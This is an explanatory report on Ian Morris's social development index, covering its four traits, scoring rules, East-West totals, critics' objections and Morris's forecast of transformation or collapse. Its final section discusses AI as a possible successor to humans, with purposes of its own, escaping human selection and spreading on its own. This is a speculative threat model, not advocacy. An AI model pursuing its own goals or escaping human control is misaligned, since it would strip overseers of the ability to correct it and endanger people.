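# Ian Morris's social development index and what it implies about an intelligence explosion

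## What does Morris's index measure, and how are the scores calculated?

Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford University, built an index that scores the most developed societies of East and West at intervals from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE. He hoped it would settle an old argument about why the West came to dominate the world. The scores first appeared with his book *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010). He published the evidence and calculations in a free technical supplement, *Social Development* (2010), which he later revised and expanded into a second book, *The Measure of Civilization* (2013).

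People who think about AI took up the index because of what its trend implies about the future. Rob Wiblin interviewed Morris twice for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice on large global problems. Before the second interview, in 2023, he wrote a forum post, *I'm interviewing historian Ian Morris on the intelligence*, which highlighted an argument Morris's 2010 book makes in passing. The argument is that long-run history should lead us to expect some form of intelligence explosion this century, and that by 2200 humanity will be either extinct or living in a world we would not recognise. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Morris had already told Stanford News (2015) that the next hundred years might produce "post-humans" as far removed from us as we are from Neanderthals.

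### The question behind the index

In the eighteenth century, intellectuals in Western Europe began to ask why their part of the world was taking over the rest, and historians still disagree. Morris sorts the answers into two camps. Long-term lock-in theories hold that, in the distant past, culture, climate, resources or beliefs set the West on course for dominance. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), he called the best-known version the "Plato-to-NATO" story and pointed out that the East Asian boom of the late twentieth century made that story much harder to believe. Short-term accident theories hold that little separated East from West even in 1800, when lucky breaks gave Europeans the power of fossil fuels.

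Morris complains that the two camps talk past each other because they define their terms differently and use different kinds of evidence. Yet both are in effect making a claim about quantity. One says the West has been ahead for hundreds or thousands of years, the other for about half a dozen generations. Scoring East and West at each date should show which is nearer the truth. Morris thinks numbers make history more explicit, though not more objective, because anyone who writes down a number has to explain where it came from, and critics then know what to attack.

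Morris's index measures social development, his term for a society's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment and get things done. His longer definition covers how people feed, clothe and house themselves, explain the world, settle disputes, and extend their power over other communities or resist being overpowered. The index does not measure moral worth or happiness. Morris gives the example of Japan, which is more developed than it was a thousand years ago because it now has cars, libraries and high-tech medicine, but whose people are not necessarily wiser, better or happier. The scores describe the pattern that a theory of Western dominance would have to explain, but they don't explain it themselves.

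### The design

Morris modeled his method on the UN Human Development Index, which the economist Mahbub ul Haq designed in 1990. That index reduces a broad idea, how far a country allows its citizens to fulfil their potential, to life expectancy, education and income per person. Morris reduced social development to four traits: energy capture, organization, war-making capacity and information technology. He says he wanted the smallest set that would cover the whole definition. He also wanted each trait to be relevant, well documented, convenient to measure, independent of the others and free of cultural taste, with experts more or less agreed on the evidence. The quality of a society's art and literature, for instance, doesn't qualify because judgments of it depend so heavily on who is judging.

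The scoring rule is the same for every trait. Whichever side did best on a trait in 2000 CE gets 250 points for it, and every other score is in proportion:

score = 250 × (level at that date ÷ best level in 2000 CE)

The four traits together can earn at most 1,000 points for the year 2000. The West scored 906.37, losing points only because the world's largest city, Tokyo, was in the East. The East scored 564.83. Morris's index has no upper limit after 2000, unlike the UN index, which stops at 1.0. He expects both sides to pass 5,000 points by 2100. He weighted the traits equally because he saw no good reason to do otherwise. The anthropologist Raoul Naroll had done the same, for the same reason, in a 1956 index.

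Morris scores only the core of each side, the most developed region of the East or the West at a given date. His "West" covers all the societies that grew out of the early farming zone around the headwaters of the Euphrates and Tigris, so it includes ancient Egypt and medieval Baghdad. His "East" covers those that grew out of the land between the Yellow and Yangzi rivers. The Western core was in Mesopotamia in 4000 BCE, moved west to include Italy under Rome, returned to the eastern Mediterranean, and after 1400 CE drifted to north-west Europe and finally the United States. The Eastern core stayed in China until the nineteenth century. Morris places it in Japan in 1900, and in Japan and eastern China in 2000.

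Scoring whole regions instead would have meant averaging industrial England with Mexico's peons and Australia's ranchers to get one Western number for 1900. Morris thought this impractical and beside the point, since the question is about the leaders. He leaves out the rest of the world on similar grounds, because by his reckoning only East Asia has scored above the West since the ice age. The index therefore follows whichever place leads each region at the time, not the life of any one people. A rise in the Western score between two dates can mean that a place improved, or that the lead passed to a different place.

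### The four traits

Energy capture is everything people take from their surroundings as food, fuel and raw materials, measured in kilocalories per person per day. Food includes animal feed, so a meat-rich modern diet counts as about 10,000 kilocalories a day, even though people who eat much more than 3,000 for long become ill. Because people can only eat so much, most of the long-run growth is in things other than food. Morris started from a 1971 diagram by the geoscientist Earl Cook, which gave rough figures for a handful of types of society, from early humans to 1970s America. He then adjusted these figures using fuel statistics and wages for recent centuries, and excavated houses, crops and traces of pollution in ice cores for older ones. He worked from the well-known dates to the obscure ones, going from 2000 back to 1700, then to the classical Mediterranean, then to the ice age, and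 filled the gaps last.

The Western series begins at 4,000 kilocalories in 14,000 BCE, reaches 31,000 in Roman Italy, 38,000 in 1800 and 92,000 in 1900, and ends at 230,000 in the United States in 2000. Morris gives that last figure the 250 points, so one point equals 920 kilocalories, and Japan's 104,000 in 2000 comes to about 113 points. Fossil fuels supplied only about 7,000 of the 38,000 kilocalories in 1800 and 41,000 of the 92,000 in 1900, when wood, crops and other plant matter still provided most of the rest.

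Morris measures organization by the population of the largest city in the core. He acknowledges that this is a proxy, but research in archaeology, anthropology and economics has found a strong, though far from perfect, link between the size of a society's biggest settlement and the complexity of its institutions. Even a chaotic city counts, and Morris told the Carnegie Council audience that ancient Rome was a "dysfunctional nightmare" of a million people, but that no earlier society could have organised even that. Every 106,800 residents earn one point, so a city of one million scores about 9.36. London scored 61.8 in 1900 with 6.6 million people, and New York scored 156.37 in 2000 with 16.7 million. The smallest score Morris records is 0.01, or roughly a thousand people, so the Western score for organization is zero before about 7500 BCE.

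Morris made two small changes to the figures for this trait between the 2010 supplement and his 2013 talk, neither of which affects anything important. The supplement puts Tokyo's population in 2000 at 26.4 million, which does not fit the figure of 106,800 people per point. In the talk he corrected it to 26.7 million, which fits. For the East's largest settlement in 4000 BCE, the supplement lists 300 people and a score of zero, while in the talk Morris gave about a thousand people and 0.01 points.

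War-making capacity has no natural unit, so Morris compares armed forces at two dates on size, firepower, range, speed and supply, and then judges how many times stronger the later one was. The United States sets the standard in 2000 with 250 points. An American M16 rifle can fire 700 to 950 rounds a minute, against 20 to 30 for the British Lee-Enfield of 1895. By common estimates, artillery became twenty times as powerful over the century, and in 1900 there were no military aircraft. Morris settles on a ratio of 50 to 1 between 2000 and 1900, which gives the West 5 points in 1900, and he calls this a "guesstimate". A further ratio of 10 to 1 gives 0.5 points for 1800. No army before 1600 scores as much as 0.2. The East scores 12.5 points in 2000, one-twentieth of the American score.

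Morris scores information technology in two steps. The first measures how many people have the skills to use the information tools of their day, which for most of recorded history means reading, writing and arithmetic. A society gets 0.5 of what Morris calls IT points for each 1 percent of adult men with full skills (able to read and write connected prose, or do more advanced mathematics). It gets 0.25 for each 1 percent with medium skills, enough for a simple sentence, and 0.15 for each 1 percent who can manage little more than their own name. Morris scores women's skills as a fraction of men's. He places all men and women in the United States of 2000 in the top group, so the country gets 50 + 50 = 100 IT points.

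The second step multiplies that number by a factor for the medium: 2.5 for the electronic media of 2000, 0.05 for the electrical media of 1900 (the age of the telegraph) and 0.01 for everything earlier. Only the first factor follows from the rules, since 100 IT points must equal 250 points on the index. The other two rest on Morris's sense that capacity grew about fiftyfold in the twentieth century and fivefold in the nineteenth. In Japan in 1900, for example, perhaps 85 percent of boys and 25 percent of girls had at least some schooling in reading and writing, which gives 30 IT points. Japan's media were still mostly pre-electrical, so its score is 30 × 0.01 = 0.3, compared with 3.19 for the West in the same year.

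Some of these choices are contestable, and Morris defends each of them. He gives purely oral cultures a score of zero because, he says, nobody has found a way to measure differences between them. He gives printing no factor of its own because he thinks it produced more and cheaper texts without changing how people store and retrieve information. He also rejects Moore's Law, the observation that computing gets twice as cost-effective about every eighteen months, as a yardstick. Taken literally, it would mean that the Western score was still too small to measure in 1970, even though the engineers of the first moon landing already had information technology worth recording.

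### Rome in 1 CE

For example, in the Western core at the start of the Common Era, energy capture of 31,000 kilocalories a day gives 33.78 points. (Dividing by 920 gives 33.70. By a calculation from Morris's tables, most of his printed energy scores before 2000 are about a quarter of one percent too high, which is far too little to matter.) The city of Rome, with a million people, adds 9.36. The legions add 0.12, about one two-thousandth of American military power in 2000. Literacy and numeracy add 0.04, which is what the rule would produce if 8 percent of men had full skills and nobody else had any.

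33.78 + 9.36 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 43.30

Energy alone makes up 78 percent of that total, and energy and city size together make up all but 0.16 points. These two traits, out of the index's four, make up nearly all of every score before the twentieth century, so what the index shows about ancient and medieval history depends almost entirely on them.

### The pattern

Morris gives these totals for some of the main dates:

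| Date | Western core | West | Eastern core | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | South-west Asia | 4.36 | Yellow and Yangzi valleys | 4.36 |
| 4000 BCE | Mesopotamia | 10.95 | Yellow and Yangzi valleys | 7.63 |
| 1 CE | Central Mediterranean | 43.30 | Yellow and Yangzi valleys | 34.20 |
| 700 CE | Egypt, Syria and Iraq | 28.47 | Yellow and Yangzi valleys | 38.91 |
| 1200 CE | Mediterranean basin | 31.33 | Yellow and Yangzi valleys | 42.73 |
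| 1700 CE | France, Britain, Netherlands | 40.98 | Yellow and Yangzi valleys | 45.29 |
| 1800 CE | France, Britain | 50.63 | Yellow and Yangzi valleys | 49.78 |
| 1900 CE | North-west Europe, United States | 170.24 | Japan | 71.09 |
| 2000 CE | United States | 906.37 | Japan, eastern China | 564.83 |

By Morris's account, the West pulls ahead soon after 14,000 BCE and leads until 541 CE, and the East then leads until 1773. These years are less exact than they look, because Morris scores each side only once a century in this period. Straight lines between his printed totals cross in about 546 and 1784 (calculated for this report from his table). The later version has broadly the same dates. Princeton University Press's summary of *The Measure of Civilization* puts the East ahead from about 550 to 1750 and the West ahead for 90 percent of the time since the ice age.

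The West led for some fourteen thousand years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing distinguished it before 1800. The East's lead of twelve centuries is an equal problem for the idea that the outcome was fixed in antiquity.

The scores also seem to have had a ceiling before the industrial revolution. Rome reached 43.30, and the Western score then fell by a third over seven centuries. China reached 42.73 in 1200, under the Song dynasty (960 to 1279), and then its score fell too. Morris attributes both peaks to a limit on energy capture, which he puts at a little over 30,000 kilocalories per person per day for a farming society. When harvests improved, population grew and ate the surplus. People could accumulate better houses, tools and clothes, but they had few ways of turning wood or stone into more food. That changed only after British entrepreneurs in the eighteenth century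 learned to turn the heat of burning coal into motion. The ceiling is only approximate, though, since the Eastern score had already reached 45.29 in 1700, before the East industrialized.

Scores rise sharply after 1800, but how sudden the rise looks depends on the graph's scale. On an ordinary scale, fitting in a score of 906 makes everything before 1800 look like a flat line along the bottom. Morris therefore prefers a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from 5 to 50 takes up as much room as the step from 50 to 500, and steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. On this scale, both curves climb for most of the time since the ice age, with some long setbacks. Morris concludes that the modern surge is an extreme case of growth that began thousands of years earlier, rather than a break with it.

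His scores only partly support that. Calculated again from his table, the Western total grew by an average of about 0.016 percent a year from 14,000 BCE to 1 CE, less than 0.01 percent a year over the next eighteen centuries, 1.2 percent a year in the nineteenth century and 1.7 percent a year in the twentieth. Growth began long before 1800, but it was slower between 1 CE and 1800 than before, and it then became more than a hundred times faster. Morris told the Carnegie Council that even on the logarithmic graph, the lines go almost vertical at the end.

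Morris considered dropping the other three traits and measuring energy alone, since cities, armies and computers are all ways of using energy. An energy-only index has much the same shape: the West leads for about as long, the East overtakes it at about the same time, and the ceiling is still there. He kept the other traits because energy capture per person in the Western core grew only two and a half times in the twentieth century, while war-making capacity rose fiftyfold and information technology almost eightyfold. War-making and information technology contributed only 8 of the West's 170 points in 1900, but they account for 492 of the 736 points it gained over the next hundred years, or two-thirds. For each of these two traits, the size of the gain depends on a ratio that Morris had to judge for himself.

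## How accurate are the scores, and what do critics object to?

Morris writes that the 530 numbers in his tables are bound to contain mistakes, and that he would probably get different figures if he started again. He calls index-building "chainsaw art". He is mainly concerned with whether the errors are big enough to change the basic shape of the history. In the supplement he answers four objections: that scoring societies dehumanizes people, that social development is the wrong thing to measure, that he chose the wrong traits, and that he got the numbers wrong.

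### Whether to score societies, and what to call the result

The charge of dehumanization has been influential in cultural history and anthropology since at least the 1960s. Morris replies that an index doesn't help with many historical questions, but that asking why the West rules means comparing quantities, which requires measurement. That seems enough to justify the index, but it does less to address the worry that readers will take a higher score to mean a better society, whatever Morris tells them.

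Kenneth Pomeranz, a historian of China, takes that worry seriously in *How Big Should Historians Think?* (2011). He has a stake in the argument, since Morris counts him among the leading short-term accident theorists. He provisionally accepts that an index can be useful if its author disclaims moral judgment strongly enough, but thinks this is harder than it sounds. For example, Morris writes of the move from foraging to farming, which often did nothing for people's welfare, that "for all the squalor, this was clearly what people wanted", and Pomeranz objects that this can only be conjecture.

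On the second objection, Morris challenges critics to name something more useful to measure. Pomeranz does so, arguing that the index really measures power. Foragers, who score very low, can transform a landscape by burning it. Song China was rich and well administered but struggled against steppe nomads, so strength in one area didn't guarantee strength in all. Pomeranz adds that "having a big wrecking ball does not constitute control", since real control over an environment also has to last.

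He seems to be right about the name. A new name would not change any of the scores, and Morris could still ask which side was ahead. But people would read a very high score differently, as meaning that a society could greatly affect its surroundings, including by accident.

### The traits and their weights

Morris replies that adding more traits would complicate the index without covering anything new, and that the alternatives he examined had poor evidence or overlapped too much. He also says that most traits rise and fall together through most of history, so any plausible set would give much the same result. This seems to conflict with his own rule that traits should be independent. If they move together, using four traits provides much less of a cross-check than it seems to.

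Pomeranz can't think of four clearly better measures, but he questions using the size of the largest city. The largest city barely grew between the first century CE and 1800, and may have shrunk, while the share of people living in towns clearly rose in both East and West. A measure based on that share would show progress where Morris finds a ceiling. The city estimates are also uncertain. Some scholars put Hangzhou, a Song capital, at two million people, though most figures are closer to Morris's one million. Using two million would raise the Eastern score for 1200 from 43 to about 52 (calculated for this report), higher than the Western score for 1800.

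Morris's weights are a bigger problem because they are equal only at the level of the best performer in 2000. In the Western total for 1800, energy accounts for 82 percent of the points, the size of the largest city 17 percent, war-making 1 percent and information technology about half of 1 percent.

Pomeranz shows that the index can produce odd results. In 1800 the West captured about 6 percent more energy per person than the East, which adds a little over two points to its score. That is more than four times the points it gains for all its military progress from 3000 BCE to the age of Napoleon. Without the energy gap, the East would have led in 1800, because it had the larger city.

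A gap of 6 percent is a weak basis for that. Climate, diet and the efficiency of stoves and machines all affect how much energy people use, regardless of what they achieve with it. Pomeranz notes that in 2008 Canada used twice as much energy per person as Japan, and North Korea nearly twice as much as the Philippines. He accepts that the 43-fold gap between the United States and Bangladesh reflects a real difference in what the two societies could do, but he doesn't trust the small gaps between East and West before 1900.

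Thomas Currie (2014), in *Developing Scales of Development*, makes the same complaint about weighting but is much less worried by it. Currie, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, finds that energy generally contributes 75 percent or more of the total score. He reports that Morris addresses this in *The Measure of Civilization* by taking the logarithm of each score before adding them up, so that a doubling counts the same for every trait. The broad pattern remains. Currie also looks at city sizes alone, which he considers the most objective of the four sets of data. Again the West starts ahead, China has the largest cities from about 600 to 1800 CE, and London takes the lead by 1900. The city sizes are still Morris's estimates, so this isn't an independent check, but it suggests that the energy figures alone don't produce the pattern.

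Changing the weights may not change the order of East and West, but it does change the amount of growth. With Morris's weights, the Western total rose 5.3-fold between 1900 and 2000, although energy and city size each grew only about 2.5-fold and the other two traits grew 50-fold or more. If he had given the traits equal weight in 1900 instead of 2000, the same evidence would show a 33-fold rise. The geometric mean of the four increases, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms, is about 12.5-fold (all figures calculated for this report). None of these is the true figure, because the traits grew at such different speeds that any single growth rate depends heavily on how they are combined.

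Pomeranz would replace the single scale with separate indices for medium-length periods, each using traits that suit the period's conditions. Each index would probably mean more, but nobody could use them to compare industrial growth with the growth of farming societies.

### War and information

Armed forces a century apart are hard to compare even with good records, so the war-making scores depend heavily on judgment. Morris says that a ratio of 100 to 1 between Western capacity in 2000 and in 1900 is probably just as plausible as the 50 to 1 he chose, and that the ratio between 1900 and 1800 could easily be 20 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. With both changes, the score for 1800 falls from 0.50 to 0.13.

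Even 100 to 1 may be too low if the scores should reflect explosive force. Morris notes that the US Eighth Air Force dropped 700,000 tons of explosive on Germany in three years of the Second World War, and that in 1961 the Soviet Union tested a single bomb equal to at least 50 million tons. But he treats nuclear weapons as one part of armed forces that still depend on older kinds of weapon. Currie is concerned that Morris scored the armies of Ming China by comparing them directly with those of the Habsburgs and Ottomans, which builds part of the East-West answer into the data.

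Morris replies that none of this matters much to the index because the early scores are so small. He is right, since halving the West's war-making score for 1900 takes only 2.5 points off a total of 170. But the twentieth-century gain in war-making is just as insensitive to the evidence, because Morris decided in advance that the strongest forces of 2000 would get 250 points. The gain is 245 points if those forces were 50 times as strong as the West's in 1900, and 247.5 if they were 100 times as strong.

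Moore's Law raises a similar problem for information technology. It implies that computing improved about ten-billionfold between 1950 and 2000, whereas Morris allows a fiftyfold improvement in media over the whole century. Counting back from 250 points in 2000 at the Moore's Law rate, the Western score would drop to 0.01, the lowest the index records, by about 1978 (calculated for this report). Morris objects that new media add to old ones instead of simply replacing them, since people with telephones still talk face to face.

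Morris is right not to measure the increase by Moore's law, which describes the cost of computing. A society doesn't handle information ten billion times better because its computers have become that much cheaper. But his own estimate of a fiftyfold increase could still be wrong. He knew of no earlier attempt to calculate it, and he considers the information scores even more open to debate than those for the other three traits.

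The choice makes little difference to comparisons between centuries, because it could lower the West's 1900 score for information technology by at most 3.19 points. It makes a big difference to the timing within the twentieth century. Under Moore's Law, the West would have had only about 2.5 points for information technology in 1990 and would have gained nearly all of its 250 points in the next ten years (calculated for this report). Morris's table has only one score per century, so it can't show whether growth was fairly steady or came in a rush at the end, which is a serious gap for anyone studying whether an intelligence explosion has precedents.

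### How big could the errors be?

Morris tests his scores by assuming he has consistently rated one side too high and the other too low, then correcting both by the same percentage at every date.

| Size of error | West raised, East lowered | West lowered, East raised |
|---|---|---|
| None | West leads 92.5 percent of the time | West leads 92.5 percent of the time |
| 10 percent | East still leads for seven centuries | West leads 56 percent of the time |
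| 20 percent | West always leads | East leads 90 percent of the time |

Morris argues that both of the theories he set out to test still fail even if his scores are off by 10 percent. But errors that large would make his case against the short-term accident view much weaker, because the West would then lead only slightly more than half the time. He accepts that errors of 15 percent might refute his argument and that errors of 20 percent certainly would. According to a calculation made for this report from his printed totals, the East's medieval lead disappears with errors of about 16 percent.

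Morris rules out errors of 20 percent because he doesn't find their implications credible. If the West's scores were 20 percent too low and the East's 20 percent too high, Rome in 1 CE would come within five points of industrial Japan in 1900. If the errors were reversed, the West would have caught up with the East only in 1828 and lost its lead in 2003. He concludes that his margin of error is probably below 10 percent and definitely below 20.

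In his EH.Net review of *The Measure of Civilization*, the economic historian Eric Jones (2013) thinks Morris is inconsistent. Morris built the index because historians' impressions conflict, but he rejects some possible scores because they conflict with what historians believe. This reasoning is partly circular. Hardly anyone would put Rome almost level with a country that had railways and steel mills, so it is fair to reject scores that do. But Morris also dismisses a version of the 10 percent test because it puts the West ahead of China in 1400, and that is much closer to the question he is trying to settle.

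Another weakness of the argument from absurdity is that it only rules out errors that are equally large at every date. Japan in 1900 is well documented, so its score is unlikely to be 20 percent too high, but evidence for the eighth century is far thinner. If Morris were wrong by 16 percent on both sides between 600 and 1700 CE and right at all other dates, the East's lead would disappear and the comparison between Rome and Japan would look normal. Currie argues that the scores come from such different methods and sources that it's hard to tell whether 10 or 20 percent is the right range to test, though he thinks errors of that size are unlikely to change the broad picture much.

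Jones also warns that errors may multiply instead of adding up. This does happen within some traits. Morris gets the war-making score for 1800 by dividing 250 by two guessed ratios, and he gets the information scores by multiplying uncertain literacy rates by a guessed factor. Before 1900 these traits contribute so little to the total score that the errors have little effect on it. Energy contributes far more. Morris estimated it by working outward from the better-known dates and filling in the gaps between them, so a mistake at one date can affect the scores for centuries on either side.

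The test also can't show whether the growth rates are right, because raising every Western score by 10 percent leaves the growth rate between any two dates unchanged. Growth rates are wrong only if the percentage error changes over time. The Western score rises by 17 percent between 1 CE and 1800. If Rome's true score were 10 percent lower and the 1800 score 10 percent higher, the rise would be 43 percent. With the opposite errors, the score would fall by 4 percent. Errors of the same size in the twentieth century would still leave the score rising to between 4.4 and 6.5 times its starting level (calculated for this report). Such errors could therefore account for all the measured growth between 1 CE and 1800, but not for the surge that followed.

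Some mistakes are arithmetic errors. The supplement gives an Eastern total of 45.29 for 1700, but the four trait scores in that row add up to 42.29. If the trait scores are right, the East in 1700 had not yet passed the old peaks of Rome and Song China, so the evidence for a ceiling is a little stronger than the printed total suggests. With straight lines drawn between the scores, the West would then overtake the East in about 1761 instead of 1784 (calculated for this report). A few other totals are off by smaller amounts. Currie also noticed that Morris places the Western core on Europe's Atlantic coast in 1500 and 1600 but takes his largest Western cities from Cairo and Constantinople. He doubts that such discrepancies, which are rare, affect the overall picture.

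### Societies that don't fit

Some societies did things that nobody would expect from their place on a scale of development. In his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Morris called such cases "a real challenge for evolutionary theory" and described the burials at Sungir, about 150 miles north-east of Moscow. About 32,000 years ago, hunter-gatherers buried their dead there in costumes covered with thousands of beads cut from bone and teeth, beside mammoth tusks that had taken hundreds of hours to straighten. Morris said that if the graves had dated from 2000 BCE, archaeologists would have assumed they belonged to a powerful chief and his family.

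The pyramids that fishing peoples built in Peru present a similar puzzle. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that early people experimented with many ways of organising themselves rather than passing through a fixed series of stages. Morris attributes the anomalies to unusually concentrated food supplies, which could let people without farms gather in one place and support large projects. This explanation fits his view that energy comes first, but his index can't test it because the index measures energy per person, not how concentrated food is. The index also leaves out Peru and begins some 16,000 years after Sungir.

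Currie raises the general problem that a single scale can show how far a society has moved but not whether different societies took different routes. He supports Morris's general approach and belongs to the team behind Seshat, a databank of past societies. Morris worked alone, while specialists on many regions contribute to Seshat. Morris also kept his list of variables as short as he could, whereas Seshat deliberately includes overlapping ones so that one can be used when evidence for another is missing.

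In 2018, Peter Turchin, Currie and colleagues published an analysis of the databank in *PNAS*. They covered 414 societies from 30 regions and combined 51 variables into nine features, including population, territory, layers of government, writing and money. A single statistical dimension accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. This supports Morris's assumption that one number can capture much of what differs between societies, and the sample covers far more of the world than his comparison of East and West. The analysis doesn't test his energy estimates, because energy capture is not among the nine features. It also doesn't test how fast development has grown since 1800, because the societies date from before the industrial era.

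## Why does Morris expect AI to bring transformation or collapse rather than stagnation?

If both cores kept growing at about their twentieth-century rates, they would reach about 5,000 points in 2103. For the West, that would be a gain about four and a half times as large as its whole rise since 14,000 BCE (calculated for this report). But Morris told 80,000 Hours in October 2023 that there was every reason to think recent trends would not continue in a straight line. His case for expecting either transformation or collapse rests on the limits that societies run into, so it could be right even if 5,000 points is far too high.

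Wiblin reminded him of three possible futures from the 2010 book. Technology might take off and make humanity or its descendants vastly more powerful, civilization might collapse completely, or life might go on much as now with faster phones and nicer houses. Morris dismisses the last of these as the world of *The Jetsons*. He thinks extinction is certain eventually, because nearly every species has died out, so the useful question is when and how. His argument against the middle path has four steps:

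1. Every kind of economy runs into limits. Hunters can't catch enough animals to feed seven billion people, and farmland can support only so many.
2. Societies that reach a limit either break through it or fall back. Rome and Song China grew about as far as farming allowed and then declined. Western Europe got through in the eighteenth century by turning to coal.
3. Fossil-fuel society is nearing a limit of its own and can't stay where it is. Its fuels are finite and burning them damages the planet. Replacing them, and cleaning up the air and oceans, would itself take transformative technology.
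4. Failure would be worse than ever before, because nuclear weapons exist and because no region would be left outside the collapse to recover first.

Morris therefore calls stability "the least plausible" future anyone could dream up.

### Could growth simply slow down?

Morris's own scores show that a society can stay close to a limit for a very long time. The Eastern score rose from 34.20 in 1 CE to 49.78 in 1800, an increase of 46 percent in eighteen centuries (calculated for this report). Dynasties changed, but most people were still farmers in 1800, and development rose very little within a lifetime. That looks a lot like stagnation. But those farmers lived on crops and wood, which grow back, while coal and oil don't. Morris's argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that a society using fossil fuels can't stagnate.

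Morris seems to be right about energy, but it's less clear that everything else must change too. A country could replace its coal plants over fifty years, grow very slowly and still be a recognizable place to live. In a paper on war that came before his 2014 book on the subject, Morris himself asked whether the long-run growth curve would flatten out once a single government covered the planet, or end in catastrophic collapse.

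Stagnation could also come first and collapse later. Wiblin pointed out that people who worry about stagnation often fear the outcome Morris describes, in which technology stalls and society then collapses under problems it can no longer solve. They disagree with Morris more about what happens in the next few decades than about whether stagnation is safe.

Wiblin also raised the common-sense objection that his life is not so different from his parents' fifty years ago. Morris answered that change comes in steps, and that the steps are getting shorter. The agricultural revolution took a few thousand years and the industrial revolution a century or two, and he expects the next one to take a couple of generations. He told the story of a turkey that is fed for 300-odd days, concludes that every day will be fine, and is then killed at Thanksgiving. Morris used the story to argue that people should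 study long-run trends, and whatever could disrupt them, instead of assuming that tomorrow will be like today. But long-run trends are also records of the past, so Morris's own forecast could fail for the same reason as the turkey's.

Many economists think technology improved faster between 1920 and 1970 than in the following fifty years. Morris says they are wrong because they look mainly at rich countries whose industrial economies have matured. He points to Japan, South Korea and China, which grew at around 10 percent a year when they adopted industrial technology. This is a weak reply, since that growth came from old technology spreading to new places, and Morris concedes that China is now slowing too. His better point is that a new technology may take decades to affect growth. Nobody who watched Boulton and Watt demonstrate their steam engine in 1776 could have foreseen a world of several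 billion people. AI's effect on growth may well be delayed in the same way, but slow growth today would look the same whether or not a boom was coming.

Wiblin's best argument for stagnation was that new ideas are getting harder to find while the supply of researchers may stop growing. Chipmakers have kept Moore's law going only by repeatedly doubling the number of researchers, because the easy improvements came first. In the past, economic growth also produced more people, and so more researchers. Now birth rates are falling, and Wiblin expects the world's working-age population to peak within about fifty years. Morris replied that even if computers never improve again, they already increase what each person can do by enough to make up for having fewer people. He gave no figures for this. Wiblin thought the risk of stagnation depends on when machines can do science, and that the worry is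 fair if that is 50 to 150 years away.

The last objection is that growth must eventually stop because the Earth has limited fuel, land and phosphorus. Morris thinks this supports his view, because machines will face different limits from people. He recalled that the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons had calculated how many horses Britain would need to match its steam engines. As Morris remembered it, the answer was hundreds of millions, far more than the country could feed, but Britain could burn coal instead. Wiblin added that nuclear power and materials from other planets could support enormous growth, although the waste heat might make the Earth hard for humans to live on. These points address the claim that growth is physically impossible, but they don't show that anyone will overcome the current limits in time, which many past societies failed to do.

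### A single global experiment

Morris sees history as a long rise in social development, interrupted by deep declines. For most of the past, people lived in thousands of largely separate local societies, so a collapse in one region did not stop development elsewhere. States across the eastern Mediterranean collapsed around 1200 BCE, and the region took centuries to recover, but the rest of the world carried on. The same was true when Rome fell. Even the Second World War left North America largely undamaged, and Morris thinks this helps explain why the devastated regions had recovered within fifty years.

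Morris's talk in Carnegie Council's *Why the West Rules--For Now* (2010) gives an example of how an outside region can help. While Western development was still below its Roman peak, the Chinese invented ocean-going ships and working guns. The earliest known gun, from Manchuria, dates to 1288, and a manuscript in Oxford showed a much better one just forty years later. By Morris's account, these inventions let Western Europeans reach and colonize the Americas, and the Atlantic trade that followed pushed them towards modern science and then industry.

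Morris says humanity gets only one attempt, because global warming, nuclear war and machine intelligence could affect everywhere at once. He had already told the Carnegie Council audience that the same five factors recur in all the great collapses: uncontrolled migration, state failure, famine, epidemics and climate change. In 2023 he ranked nuclear war above all other threats. Countries have cut the number of warheads by about 90 percent since the 1980s, but he thinks those that remain could probably do as much damage in a day as the whole Second World War did. Many others also worry about a global collapse. *Humanity's Endgame* (Wismayer, 2025) discusses a new history of societal collapse by an expert in existential risk, who thinks globalized society is moving closer to collapse.

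The claim that there is no longer an outside seems mostly right, but a global disaster need not be equally bad everywhere. Wiblin suggested that a nuclear war might delay the next stage of development by a century instead of preventing it. Morris accepted that history has such cycles, and said that collapses have become bigger and more abrupt and recoveries faster. The index gives little support for faster recoveries. The West didn't regain its 1 CE level until about 1724, based on straight lines drawn between his scores (calculated for this report). The twentieth-century recovery is too short to appear in a table with one score per century.

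### From merging with machines to being replaced by them

The last chapter of Morris's 2010 book describes a race between the singularity, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's name for technological change so fast that it seems instantaneous, and "nightfall", a collapse worse than any in history. In the good outcome, Morris expected people to merge with their technology. He imagined everyone in the developed cores having instant recall of all the world's information, with their brains networked "like—or into—a giant computer". AI was not yet central to his account. In the earlier interview, which Wiblin and Harris published as *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (2022) a few months before ChatGPT came out, he still gave the leading role to a combination of genetics, nanotechnology and computing.

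By 2023 Morris doubted that minds and machines would merge. He expected a machine intelligence to have purposes of its own, and he saw no reason why making Kurzweil live forever should be a high priority for it. Wiblin compared merging to building an aeroplane out of birds, which would only make the plane worse. Morris agreed, and said that engineers had beaten humans at chess by using computing power in a way no human could, without trying to make computers think like people.

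In 2010 Morris described transformation as humans becoming something greater, but by 2023 he thought something else might take their place. He treats AI as a new kind of being because animal brains are the only thing anyone can compare it with, however imperfectly. Human intelligence evolved without anyone planning it, and neural networks are already helping to create better networks, so he expects them to develop some form of consciousness, perhaps one that people can understand no better than a tree understands a person.

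Wiblin made the evolutionary argument without relying on consciousness, which seems wise, since bacteria evolve without it. Evolution only requires things that copy themselves with changes, with some versions spreading more than others. Developers already alter models and run many copies of the useful ones. But farmers have also bred cattle and wheat for thousands of years and remained in control of them. To become a successor, AI would have to escape selection by humans and spread on its own, and Wiblin acknowledged that the models of 2023 couldn't yet do this.

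Morris draws on two precedents that point to different futures. The first is the Neanderthals, who died out after *Homo sapiens* appeared. The second is the horse, an example he takes from a paper by Matt Lowenstein, a colleague at Stanford. People domesticated horses about 5,000 years ago, and horse numbers grew enormously as people found more uses for them. Then the internal combustion engine made horses redundant, and their numbers fell by more than 90 percent in the twentieth century, although they did not go extinct.

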